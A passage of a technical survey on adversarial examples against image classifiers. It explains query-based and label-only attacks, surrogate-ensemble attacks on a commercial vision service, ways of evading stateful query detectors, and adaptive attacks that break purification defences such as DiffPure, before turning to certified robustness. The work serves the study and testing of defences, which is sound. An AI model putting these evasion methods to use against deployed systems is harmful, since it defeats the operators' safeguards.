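Keeping a model's details secret gives some protection against an attacker who has one surrogate and one attempt. Such an attacker would succeed against the average deepfake detector less than 20% of the time. But attackers can sometimes guess the details. Developers often start from public pretrained networks, so an attacker can try the popular ones. If the owner uses a well-known type of defence, a public example of it may serve as the surrogate. Switching at random between several purifiers adds little protection if one perturbation defeats most of them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers instead give the defences different weaknesses, for example by training them to have unrelated gradients.

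Secrecy protects much less against an attacker who can keep trying. Mamede and colleagues' strict test hid the architecture and at least part of the training data from the attacker, but for nearly two thirds of the images, at least one of the prepared perturbations still worked. An attacker needs only a service that accepts uploads and reveals whether each one passed to find a perturbation that works.

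## Query attacks: learning from a hidden model's answers

An attacker who can query the victim model with images can use its outputs to improve a perturbation, even without a good surrogate. Some services return a score for every class, usually a probability, while others return only the most likely label. Attackers can use scores to tell whether a small change to the image helped, but a label usually stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary, so label-only attacks have to search differently.

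### Estimating a gradient from scores

From the scores, the attacker can compute a loss L, such as the cross-entropy. Backpropagation is impossible without the victim's parameters, but the attacker can measure the slope of the loss by raising one pixel value by a small amount h, then lowering it by h:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. To see why, expand both losses around x:

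L(x ± h·eᵢ) = L(x) ± h · ∂L/∂xᵢ + ½h² · ∂²L/∂xᵢ² ± …

Subtracting the expansion of L(x − h) from that of L(x + h) cancels L(x) and the h² term and leaves 2h times the slope, with a small error. If the loss is 0.512 after raising the value by 0.01 and 0.508 after lowering it by the same amount, the estimated slope is 0.004 / 0.02 = 0.2. ZOO estimates gradients from such finite differences. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) lists it among the best-known query attacks.

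Estimating each value in the gradient takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph. Ten PGD steps on the photograph would take over three million.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) reduce the cost by changing all the values at once. The attacker draws m random directions uₖ from a Gaussian distribution and computes

g = (1/2σm) Σₖ [ L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ) ] uₖ,

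where σ sets the size of the test steps. Each bracket, divided by 2σ, is approximately the slope along uₖ. Directions that raise the loss get a positive weight and those that lower it a negative one, so on average the sum points along the gradient.

For an image with d values, a gradient estimated from m directions has a cosine of roughly √(m/(m + d)) with the true gradient. On CIFAR-10, 50 directions, which take 100 queries, give a cosine of about 0.13. A step of fixed ℓ2 length along this estimate has about an eighth of the effect of a white-box step, but the attacker can take 61 such steps with the queries needed for one full finite-difference gradient. On ImageNet, the same number of directions gives a cosine of only about 0.018, so many attacks search a smaller space, such as an image's low-frequency patterns.

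### Random search

Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, uses random search. It repeatedly picks a random square in the image and sets the perturbation there to +ε or −ε in each colour channel. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead in the victim's scores shrinks, and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and each attempt takes one query. Like FGSM, the attack always uses the full ε.

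*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks. Square Attack was the best of the score-based random searches. With perturbations of up to 32/255, every score-based attack except NES fooled undefended models 100% of the time, and NES reached 79%. With perturbations of up to 1/255, none exceeded 31%.

Success also depends heavily on the target model and the image. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, gave Square Attack 500 queries per image and a large perturbation budget of at least 32/255. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 98 of 100 ImageNet photographs but a ViT-B on only 26. Zheng and colleagues found that every attack needed many more queries for images far from a decision boundary. Since their average query counts cover only successful attacks, a low average can hide many failures.

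### Working from labels alone

Finite differences don't help when the victim returns only a label, because both test images normally get the same label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the search must therefore stay close to the decision boundary, where small changes alter the label. Label-only attacks start from an image that the victim already misclassifies and move it towards the original.

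Boundary Attack starts from random noise or, for a targeted attack, from a photograph of the target class. The attacker repeatedly moves the image a small random step sideways and a small step towards the original. If the victim still gives a wrong label, or the target label in a targeted attack, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another step. The image gradually comes to resemble the original, but the victim still misclassifies it.

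HopSkipJump uses the labels to choose a direction:

1. Run a binary search on the straight line between the misclassified image and the original, stopping just on the wrong side of the boundary. Ten queries locate this point to about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Send the victim many copies of this point with small random perturbations, and record which ones it misclassifies.
3. Average these random perturbations, giving a minus sign to those that restored the correct label. The result points roughly straight away from the boundary, into the misclassified region.
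4. Move the image in this direction and return to step 1. Unless the image was already as close as it could get, the line back to the original now crosses the boundary at a nearer point.

Near a boundary, labels are almost as informative as scores. If the boundary is roughly flat, 100 labels on CIFAR-10 give a direction whose cosine similarity to the correct one is about 0.14, close to what NES gets from 100 scores. But an attack that sees only labels has to start far from the original image and keep finding the boundary again.

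These attacks start from an image the model already misclassifies, so their success rate means little without the distance between the final image and the original. In Chistyakova and Pautov's tests, HopSkipJump found a misclassified image for all 100 photographs within about 500 queries. But the ℓ∞ size of its perturbations averaged 44% more than Square Attack's already large budget on the ResNet-50, and more than twice that budget on the ViT-B.

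Zheng and colleagues found that random search generally beat gradient estimation for untargeted label-only attacks under ℓ∞ budgets. One random-search method, SignFlip, shrinks the perturbation slightly, reverses the sign of a few randomly chosen values and keeps the result if the model still misclassifies the image.

### Victims with adversarial training

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested black-box attacks on RobustBench models, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Square Attack and SignFlip were limited to 1,000 queries per image, while BASES combines queries with surrogates. The table shows the percentage of images on which each untargeted attack changed the victim model's answer, and the last column gives the best of ten transfer attacks. All the surrogates had only ordinary training.

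| Adversarially trained victim | AutoAttack (white-box) | Square Attack (scores) | SignFlip (labels) | BASES (scores and surrogates) | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Models that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted these attacks better too. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Square Attack worked equally well against Swin-B and Swin-L, even though Swin-L has more than twice as many parameters.

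These figures seem to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' results, in which SignFlip succeeded more than 70% of the time against adversarially trained ResNets, even with a chosen target label. The difference is likely because they allowed far more queries, up to 10,000 even for untargeted label-only attacks, and probably larger perturbations. A low success rate after 1,000 queries therefore does not show that an attacker who makes more queries would fail.

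Zheng and colleagues also tested two defences that leave the network unchanged. RND adds a little random noise to every query, which obscures the small differences between scores. This mainly increased the number of queries that attacks needed. AAA adjusts the scores to lead the attacker in the wrong direction. It greatly reduced attack success when queries were limited, but it does not protect against attacks that don't use scores.

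### Combining queries with surrogates

An attacker can use surrogates to generate perturbations, then query the victim to find out which ones work. BASES, the attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, gives the loss of each of 20 surrogates its own weight, whereas an ordinary ensemble attack weights them equally. The first query still uses equal weights. If it fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, computes one image with that surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, and sends both to the victim. The attacker keeps the weights that bring the victim closer to the target label and starts from them when adjusting the next surrogate. The search covers 20 weights instead of the image's 150,528 pixel values.

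With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at most 50 queries, BASES produced the chosen label on 95.9% of 1,000 images for a VGG-19, using 3.0 queries on average. For a DenseNet-121 and a ResNeXt-50, it averaged 1.8 queries and succeeded more than 99% of the time. Two earlier combined attacks, TREMBA and GFCS, took 70 to 101 queries on these models and succeeded 85% to 95% of the time.

Much of this efficiency comes from ordinary transfer. On the VGG-19, the first query, which uses nothing learned from the victim, succeeded 54% of the time. The method also saves queries by doing more computation, and preparing one image on 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

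BASES also changed the top label from Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, for 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries and a budget of 12/255. This is a fairly lenient test, because the service returns about ten labels per image and several may be correct. If the victim returns only labels, the attacker can run the search against another surrogate and try the resulting images on the victim one by one. This fooled five of six models almost every time, but the sixth, a large vision transformer, only 63% of the time.

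*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an attack with over 95% untargeted success on six undefended ImageNet models at a perturbation limit of 16/255, typically using one to three queries. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the best score-based attack and the best label-only attack both used surrogate models.

These low query counts depend on surrogates that resemble the victim. At 4/255, with ten surrogates, BASES fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.1% of images but its adversarially trained counterpart on only 2.8%. Quadrupling the computation did not help. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained surrogates, success against the robust Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, more than Square Attack achieved. One of these surrogates was a smaller Swin from the same research team as the victim, so the match was unusually close. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same change reduced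 success to 17.9%. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates also worked slightly better on ordinary victims, but they used much lighter training and a budget four times as large.

### A guarantee and its conditions

None of these attacks is certain to succeed. Chistyakova and Pautov proposed one in March 2026 that provably finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, under certain conditions. It trains its own surrogate from the victim's answers:

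1. Ask the victim to label the original image and the 299 most similar images from a random pool.
2. Train a small network until it reproduces all the victim's answers.
3. Attack this surrogate within an ℓ∞ distance δ of the original.
4. Send the result to the victim. If it fails, add it to the training set with the victim's answer.
5. Shrink the search region so that the next image can differ from this one by at most t times as much as this one differed from the last, with t slightly below 1. Return to step 2.

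The proof needs three conditions. The surrogate must match every answer so far, with its top score ahead of the next by more than 2ε, where ε is a fixed margin, not the perturbation budget. Its scores must change by at most γ times the largest change to any pixel value. The attack on the surrogate must also succeed in every round, however small the region becomes. The method then succeeds by round n if

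tⁿ⁻¹ ≤ ε / (δγ).

After that many rounds, two successive images are so close that the surrogate's scores for them differ by less than ε, so it gives both the same label. That label is wrong, because the attack on the surrogate succeeded. The surrogate has learned to give the earlier image the same label as the victim does, so the victim must have misclassified that image too.

The third condition cannot hold indefinitely if the victim classifies everything within δ correctly, because each failed image trains the surrogate to classify nearby images correctly too, until the attack on the surrogate fails. The theorem therefore cannot show in advance that a particular victim is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov argue that a suitable surrogate can meet the conditions in practice, and they name relaxing the third as future work.

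The number of rounds can also be large. With the paper's settings of t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125, and invented example values of ε = 0.1 and γ = 10, the bound is about 250 rounds. The ImageNet tests allowed 500 queries, including 300 for the initial labels. The attack still succeeded on all 100 photographs for both victim models, with smaller ℓ∞ perturbations than the other label-only attacks. On the ResNet-50, its perturbations averaged less than half the size of HopSkipJump's.

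### Detecting the search

Query attacks send many nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each image by itself. Such a defence is called stateful because it keeps a record of earlier queries. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), these defences usually have a store of past queries, a feature extractor that turns each image into a compact description, a similarity threshold and a response. The system compares each new image with everything in the store and, if any match is too close, rejects the query or bans the account.

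Chen and colleagues' detector used a trained network to measure similarity. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised it for working only on small datasets and for clearing its memory after each detection, which lets a persistent attacker continue with several accounts. The paper's own detector, also called Blacklight, was designed to run at larger scale and reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%.

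Those attacks were not designed to avoid detection, however. Chen and colleagues had themselves introduced attacks that disguise the connection between queries. In later adaptive evaluations, attackers could often keep their queries different enough to avoid detection and still learn from the answers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) concludes that comparing individual pairs of queries is not robust. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack.

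A looser threshold would flag more of these attacks but also more honest users. Successive stills from a security camera, for example, can look like an attack. Another approach flags accounts that send many images close to a decision boundary, but by the time an account has sent that many, the attacker may have nearly succeeded.

### Cost, reliability and visibility

A transfer attack sends no probing queries, so a defence that stores and compares queries can't detect it. The attacker needs computation and suitable surrogate models, and finds out whether the image works only when using it. A pure query attack needs no surrogate and little computation, and the attacker knows when it has succeeded. But it can take thousands of queries per image, which a service may charge for, limit or notice.

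Neither query attacks nor transfer attacks are always more reliable. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack, a query attack, succeeded more than five times as often as the best transfer attack from ordinary surrogates. On the robust Swin-L, a transfer attack from one adversarially trained surrogate had a success rate of 9.0%, slightly higher than Square Attack's 8.7% with up to 1,000 queries. Both rates were far below the 26.0% that AutoAttack reached with full access to the model.

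Combined attacks are the hardest for a query store to catch when the surrogates are good, because they may need only one query. BASES needed only one for more than half of the images in the VGG-19 test, which would leave the store no earlier query to match. If an attack needs a second or third query, the store could still match those images to the first, because they resemble it.

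## Filtering, purifying and detecting adversarial images

A query store detects suspicious patterns across many images, but other defences treat each image separately. They clean it before it reaches the classifier, add randomness to the computation, or reject the image as suspicious. These defences are attractive because an owner can usually put them in front of an existing classifier without the extra computing that adversarial training requires. Many scored well in their inventors' own tests but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the particular defence in mind.

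### Filters, compression and noise

An adversarial perturbation usually looks like faint noise, so smoothing the image might remove it. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a median filter takes the middle value. A bilateral filter averages too, but it gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so edges stay sharp:

x′(p) = (1/W) Σ_q x(q) · G(‖p − q‖) · G′(|x(p) − x(q)|).

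Here p and q are pixel positions, G and G′ are bell-shaped functions, and W makes the weights add up to 1. JPEG compression instead discards fine detail that people hardly notice.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, compared several of these preprocessing methods on a small CIFAR-10 network, training it with each one in place. They used two attacks, both with a budget of about 8/255. One followed ordinary gradients for 10 steps, and the other took 50 steps and averaged two gradients at each.

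| Preprocessing | Unaltered images | Ordinary gradients | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filters alone give almost no protection. A filter followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so an attacker who computes gradients through both finds perturbations that survive the filtering.

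Noise seems to do better because the attacker computes a gradient for one random draw and the classifier then uses another. The longer attack with averaged gradients removed about half of this advantage. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found a similar drop when AI agents read images of web-shop pages. Once the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

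### Detectors

A detector is a second model that judges whether someone has tampered with an image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that it behaves like one more ordinary two-class classifier, which suggests that it has an ordinary classifier's weaknesses. An attacker who knows the detector can fool both models at once by minimising

L(f, x + δ, t) + c · L(g, x + δ, "unaltered"),

where f is the classifier, t the target label, g the detector and c a weight that balances the two aims. If the detector checks some statistic of the image instead, the attacker adds a term for that statistic. Carlini and Wagner used purpose-built losses of this kind in 2017 to defeat ten published detectors. A detector also has a cost when nobody is attacking, because it will reject some honest images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

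### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which replaces the simple filter with a diffusion model. The diffusion model is trained only on ordinary images and needs no information about the attack or the classifier.

1. Reduce the contrast of the incoming image x slightly and add Gaussian noise g, which gives √α · x + √(1 − α) · g.
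2. Let the diffusion model estimate the noise and remove a little of it, adding a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Repeat step 2 about a hundred times, until the noise is gone.
4. Classify the result.

The setting t*, between 0 and 1, determines α and therefore how much noise is added. With a standard noise schedule, t* = 0.1 makes α about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels. The adversarial perturbation, by comparison, changes each value by at most 8 levels.

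Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise in this way always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of ordinary images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The denoising steps should then lead to a picture much like the original. However, the theorem does not establish how close the distributions get. A perturbation that uses the whole budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.7, but the noise typically moves the image by only about 0.16 along that direction. The noise therefore cannot hide the perturbation by itself, and the diffusion model has to remove both.

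Too much noise destroys the image. When Nie and colleagues raised the noise level t* from 0.075 to 0.1, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02%, while accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients rose from 77.43% to 81.40%. Under AutoAttack, they reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 40.93% on ImageNet at 4/255 with a ResNet-50. Both figures were higher than those of the adversarially trained networks in their comparison.

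DiffPure also seemed to handle types of attack that were not used in adversarial training. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it kept 70.9% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1 and 55.0% against an attack that bends the image slightly. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations kept 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively.

DiffPure makes classification much slower. On a V100 graphics processor, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it. For an ImageNet photograph, which needs more noise and so more denoising steps, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds. Nie and colleagues concluded that the method was too slow for real-time use. Faster samplers have since appeared, but every denoising step still requires a pass through a large network.

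### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if the nearest adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer help an attacker find them. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest tenth, and a classifier answers "cat" if one particular rounded value is at least 0.6 and "dog" otherwise. In a photograph of a cat, the value is 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the answer is correct. A tiny change to 0.56 does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can lower the value to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5, and the classifier then answers "dog".

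When rounding makes the gradient zero, the usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which skips the rounding during backpropagation. The gradient is then no longer zero, and a single step of 0.03 in the right direction crosses the decision boundary. Amini and colleagues did not report this pass-through test for MeanSparse.

Randomness masks gradients in another way, which attackers can overcome by averaging the gradients over many draws. This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the gradient for one colour value is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the other 40%. An attacker who uses one draw steps in the wrong direction 40% of the time. The average of 100 draws has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

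A third problem is that backpropagation through a long computation such as DiffPure's normally takes more memory than a graphics processor has, because it stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Evaluators can also compute gradients through a version of the process with fewer denoising steps, or use gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image after each step and recomputes everything else when needed. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient in roughly twice the computing time.

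### The record of re-tests

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Researchers who proposed defences then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), however, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences whose creators had tried to test them this way.

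Combining weak defences did not help much either. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles of input transformations with adaptive attacks and found them less robust than expected. Earlier purifiers also had low robust accuracy in Nie and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10: 9% for PixelDefend, which repairs images with a generative model, and 15% for ME-Net, which deletes pixels and reconstructs them.

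A year after DiffPure was published, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed gradients through it and similar defences instead of relying on BPDA. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255. The first three defences use diffusion or a closely related process, and DISCO rebuilds the image with another kind of network.

| Defence | BPDA | Gradients through the defence |
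|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA replaces the whole purifier with a pass-through, which poorly approximates a process that changes the image so much. The choice of attack also mattered. With gradients from the shortened process, DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with averaged gradients. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that purifiers do better than adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack but worse under averaged PGD, so the choice of attack can reverse the ranking. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences, yet uses it, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training.

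### Where diffusion purification stands

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) made the most careful measurements so far in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They used gradient checkpointing to attack DiffPure with exact gradients, averaging them over 20 draws at each of 100 steps. Because DiffPure's result can change from run to run, they purified each attacked image 50 times and classified it by the average output.

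On 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, accuracy was 41.76%, compared with the published 70.64%. BPDA had left accuracy at 86.08% on the same images. On 100 ImageNet photographs at 4/255, accuracy was 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a wider network, compared with published figures of 40.93% and 44.39%. With so few ImageNet photographs, chance could shift these results by several points, but it would not explain the 19-point gap for the ResNet-50.

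An older purifier, which cleans images with 1,500 steps of random sampling from an energy-based model, did much worse. Its published robust accuracy was 54.9%. Du and colleagues retrained it with a smoother activation function so that exact gradients would work well. The retrained version scored 49.8% under the old kind of attack but only 6.08% under their own.

Evaluators can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and purified each resulting image 50 times, accuracy was 61.57%. An evaluator who counts an image as broken as soon as one random run misclassifies it attributes chance errors to the attack.

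DiffPure remains partly effective. Its accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 77.65% in Du and colleagues' test, close to the published 78.58%. Averaging 50 purifications also raised its clean accuracy to about 93%, though this took 50 times the computation. But at the usual ℓ∞ budget, its accuracy of 42% is far below the 67% that Wang, Pang and colleagues reached by adversarially training a network of the same architecture with 20 million generated images. Their network also classifies an image in a single pass.

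Attacks outside the usual budgets can do more damage. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers with DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes limited by a measure of perceptual similarity. Both purifiers fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The changes may exceed 8/255, so this result is not comparable with the others. It does fit the way purifiers work, since a denoiser is unlikely to remove a smooth pattern that could belong to a natural picture. An attacker may not need access to the purifier, as large surrogate ensembles and images computed through a different purifier also work against DiffPure.

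### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to avoid the costs of both purification and adversarial training. It needs one pass through an ordinary convolutional network. The network receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise and other random changes. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers then give their own scores, and an operation called CrossMax combines them:

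1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. Take the third-highest result for each class as its final score.

This should prevent one badly fooled layer from deciding the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 without adversarial training. They also showed that a large perturbation towards "cat" produced features of a cat. Robust networks often have this property, which suggested that gradients through the defence were meaningful.

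In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset. Each row with a plus sign adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
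| + a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more draws, tuned steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques. The decisive change was to compute the perturbation on a copy of the model without CrossMax and then apply it to the full defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, these perturbations should have failed. They worked better than those computed on the full defence, so CrossMax had mainly been masking gradients. Plots of the loss also showed this masking, with sharp spikes that became much smoother when the randomness was averaged out.

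### Noise and bilateral filters on top of adversarial training

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues proposed adding preprocessing to adversarial training rather than replacing it. The preprocessor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, then applies a bilateral filter many times. They theorise that the noise defeats attacks that work only in thin regions around an image, while the filtering defeats attacks that lie far from any natural picture. Their proof assumes that the filter leaves unaltered images exactly as they were, which they acknowledge no real filter does.

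Their largest CIFAR-10 model, a WideResNet-82-12, reached 73.00% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over random draws. This was slightly below the pre-MeanSparse record of 73.71%, held by Bartoldson and colleagues. Standard AutoAttack, which is unsuitable for a random defence, gave 74.32%, 0.6 points above that record. Clean accuracy was also lower than the record model's, at 90.12% compared with 93.68%. The WideResNet-82-12 had about half as many parameters as the record model and trained on a tenth as many generated images.

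They ran an adaptive attack that left out the noise and computed gradients through the bilateral filters alone, reasoning that the noise averages to zero. At the standard budget, the preprocessor still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points over the same networks without it. However, the reasoning is not exact, because a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values, so the average of many filtered noisy images differs from one filtered clean image. The attack also had only 10 iterations, and a separate PGD attack averaged gradients over only two draws per step. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 100 draws and 400 steps to break their target.

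Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking explains part of the benefit. The preprocessor's advantage was especially large for perturbations above 8/255, but not under their adaptive attack. A bilateral filter is differentiable, so an evaluator could run a much better test by computing exact gradients through the whole preprocessor with many more draws.

The evidence that the method scales is mixed. The method reaches a given AutoAttack score with less training compute, but its lead shrinks as models grow. In the fitted lines, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 3.3 points to the score with the preprocessor, compared with 4.2 points for earlier models without it. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone did as well as noise and filtering together.

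### Checks that make a result credible

No single test can prove that a defence works, but several can expose a misleading number.

- **Attack the whole defence.** The gradients should pass through every part of it, exactly if possible. *ADBM* (2024) argues that the high cost of doing this for DiffPure is worthwhile because cheaper tests give a false sense of security.
- **Increase the effort until accuracy stops falling.** This applies to steps, restarts and random draws. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, more draws helped up to about 100 and brought no consistent improvement after that.
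- **Remove or simplify suspicious parts.** The evaluator should attack a copy without the rounding, randomness or unusual voting rule, and try the resulting images on the full defence.
- **Test the attack on a model known to be vulnerable.** Zimmermann and colleagues devised a way to do this by retraining a defence's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed only 60% of these tests, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.
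- **Compare with the same classifier without the defence.** SODEF, another test-time defence, appeared to raise an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%. With full gradients Lee and Kim measured 49.28%, so the network was better off without it.
- **Do not rely on a reassuring sign.** Nie and colleagues took DiffPure's 85.42% accuracy under Square Attack as evidence against masking. Exact gradients later proved them wrong. A gradient-free attack that fails may just be weak.
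- **Save the attacked images and check them with separate code.** The first version of Zhang and colleagues' own evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. Fort found it, and they corrected their results.
- **Release the model.** Fort and Lakshminarayanan's highest figures came from larger models that they had not published, so Zhang and colleagues could test only what the public code produced.

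## Certified robustness

Many of the defences in the previous section looked strong until researchers tested them with stronger attacks. A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular image within the budget alters the classifier's answer, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

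A model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses the linear classifier as an example of a model that is easy to certify but can still be fragile, because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, however small that distance is. Ordinary deep networks have no such formula, so most certified defences build or train the classifier to make a useful bound easy to compute.

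### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one that decides by vote. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose that f gives this answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

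R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of values lie below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

The proof looks for the classifier f that would be most vulnerable.

1. An attacker moves the image by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and f may answer differently on some of them.
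2. Of all the classifiers that give the majority answer on a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes is linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For this classifier, only the noise along δ matters, and that noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Since a share p of the copies falls on the near side, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image.
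4. The attack brings the image closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the majority's share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. A perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the majority's share to 87% at worst. The proof assumes nothing about how f works. Nobody could certify a larger radius from p alone, because f might be the linear classifier in step 2.

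Computing p exactly is impossible for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many give that answer.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in place of p to certify a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

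The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying a large radius also requires many copies. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is about 0.99993, which certifies a radius of only 3.8σ, even if f would give the same answer to every image. The limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 4.3σ with a million.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but it gave no radius, and the classifier abstained on 12% of the images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

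More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the picture. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1. The base classifier must train on noisy images, or it will rarely recognise the copies.

### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

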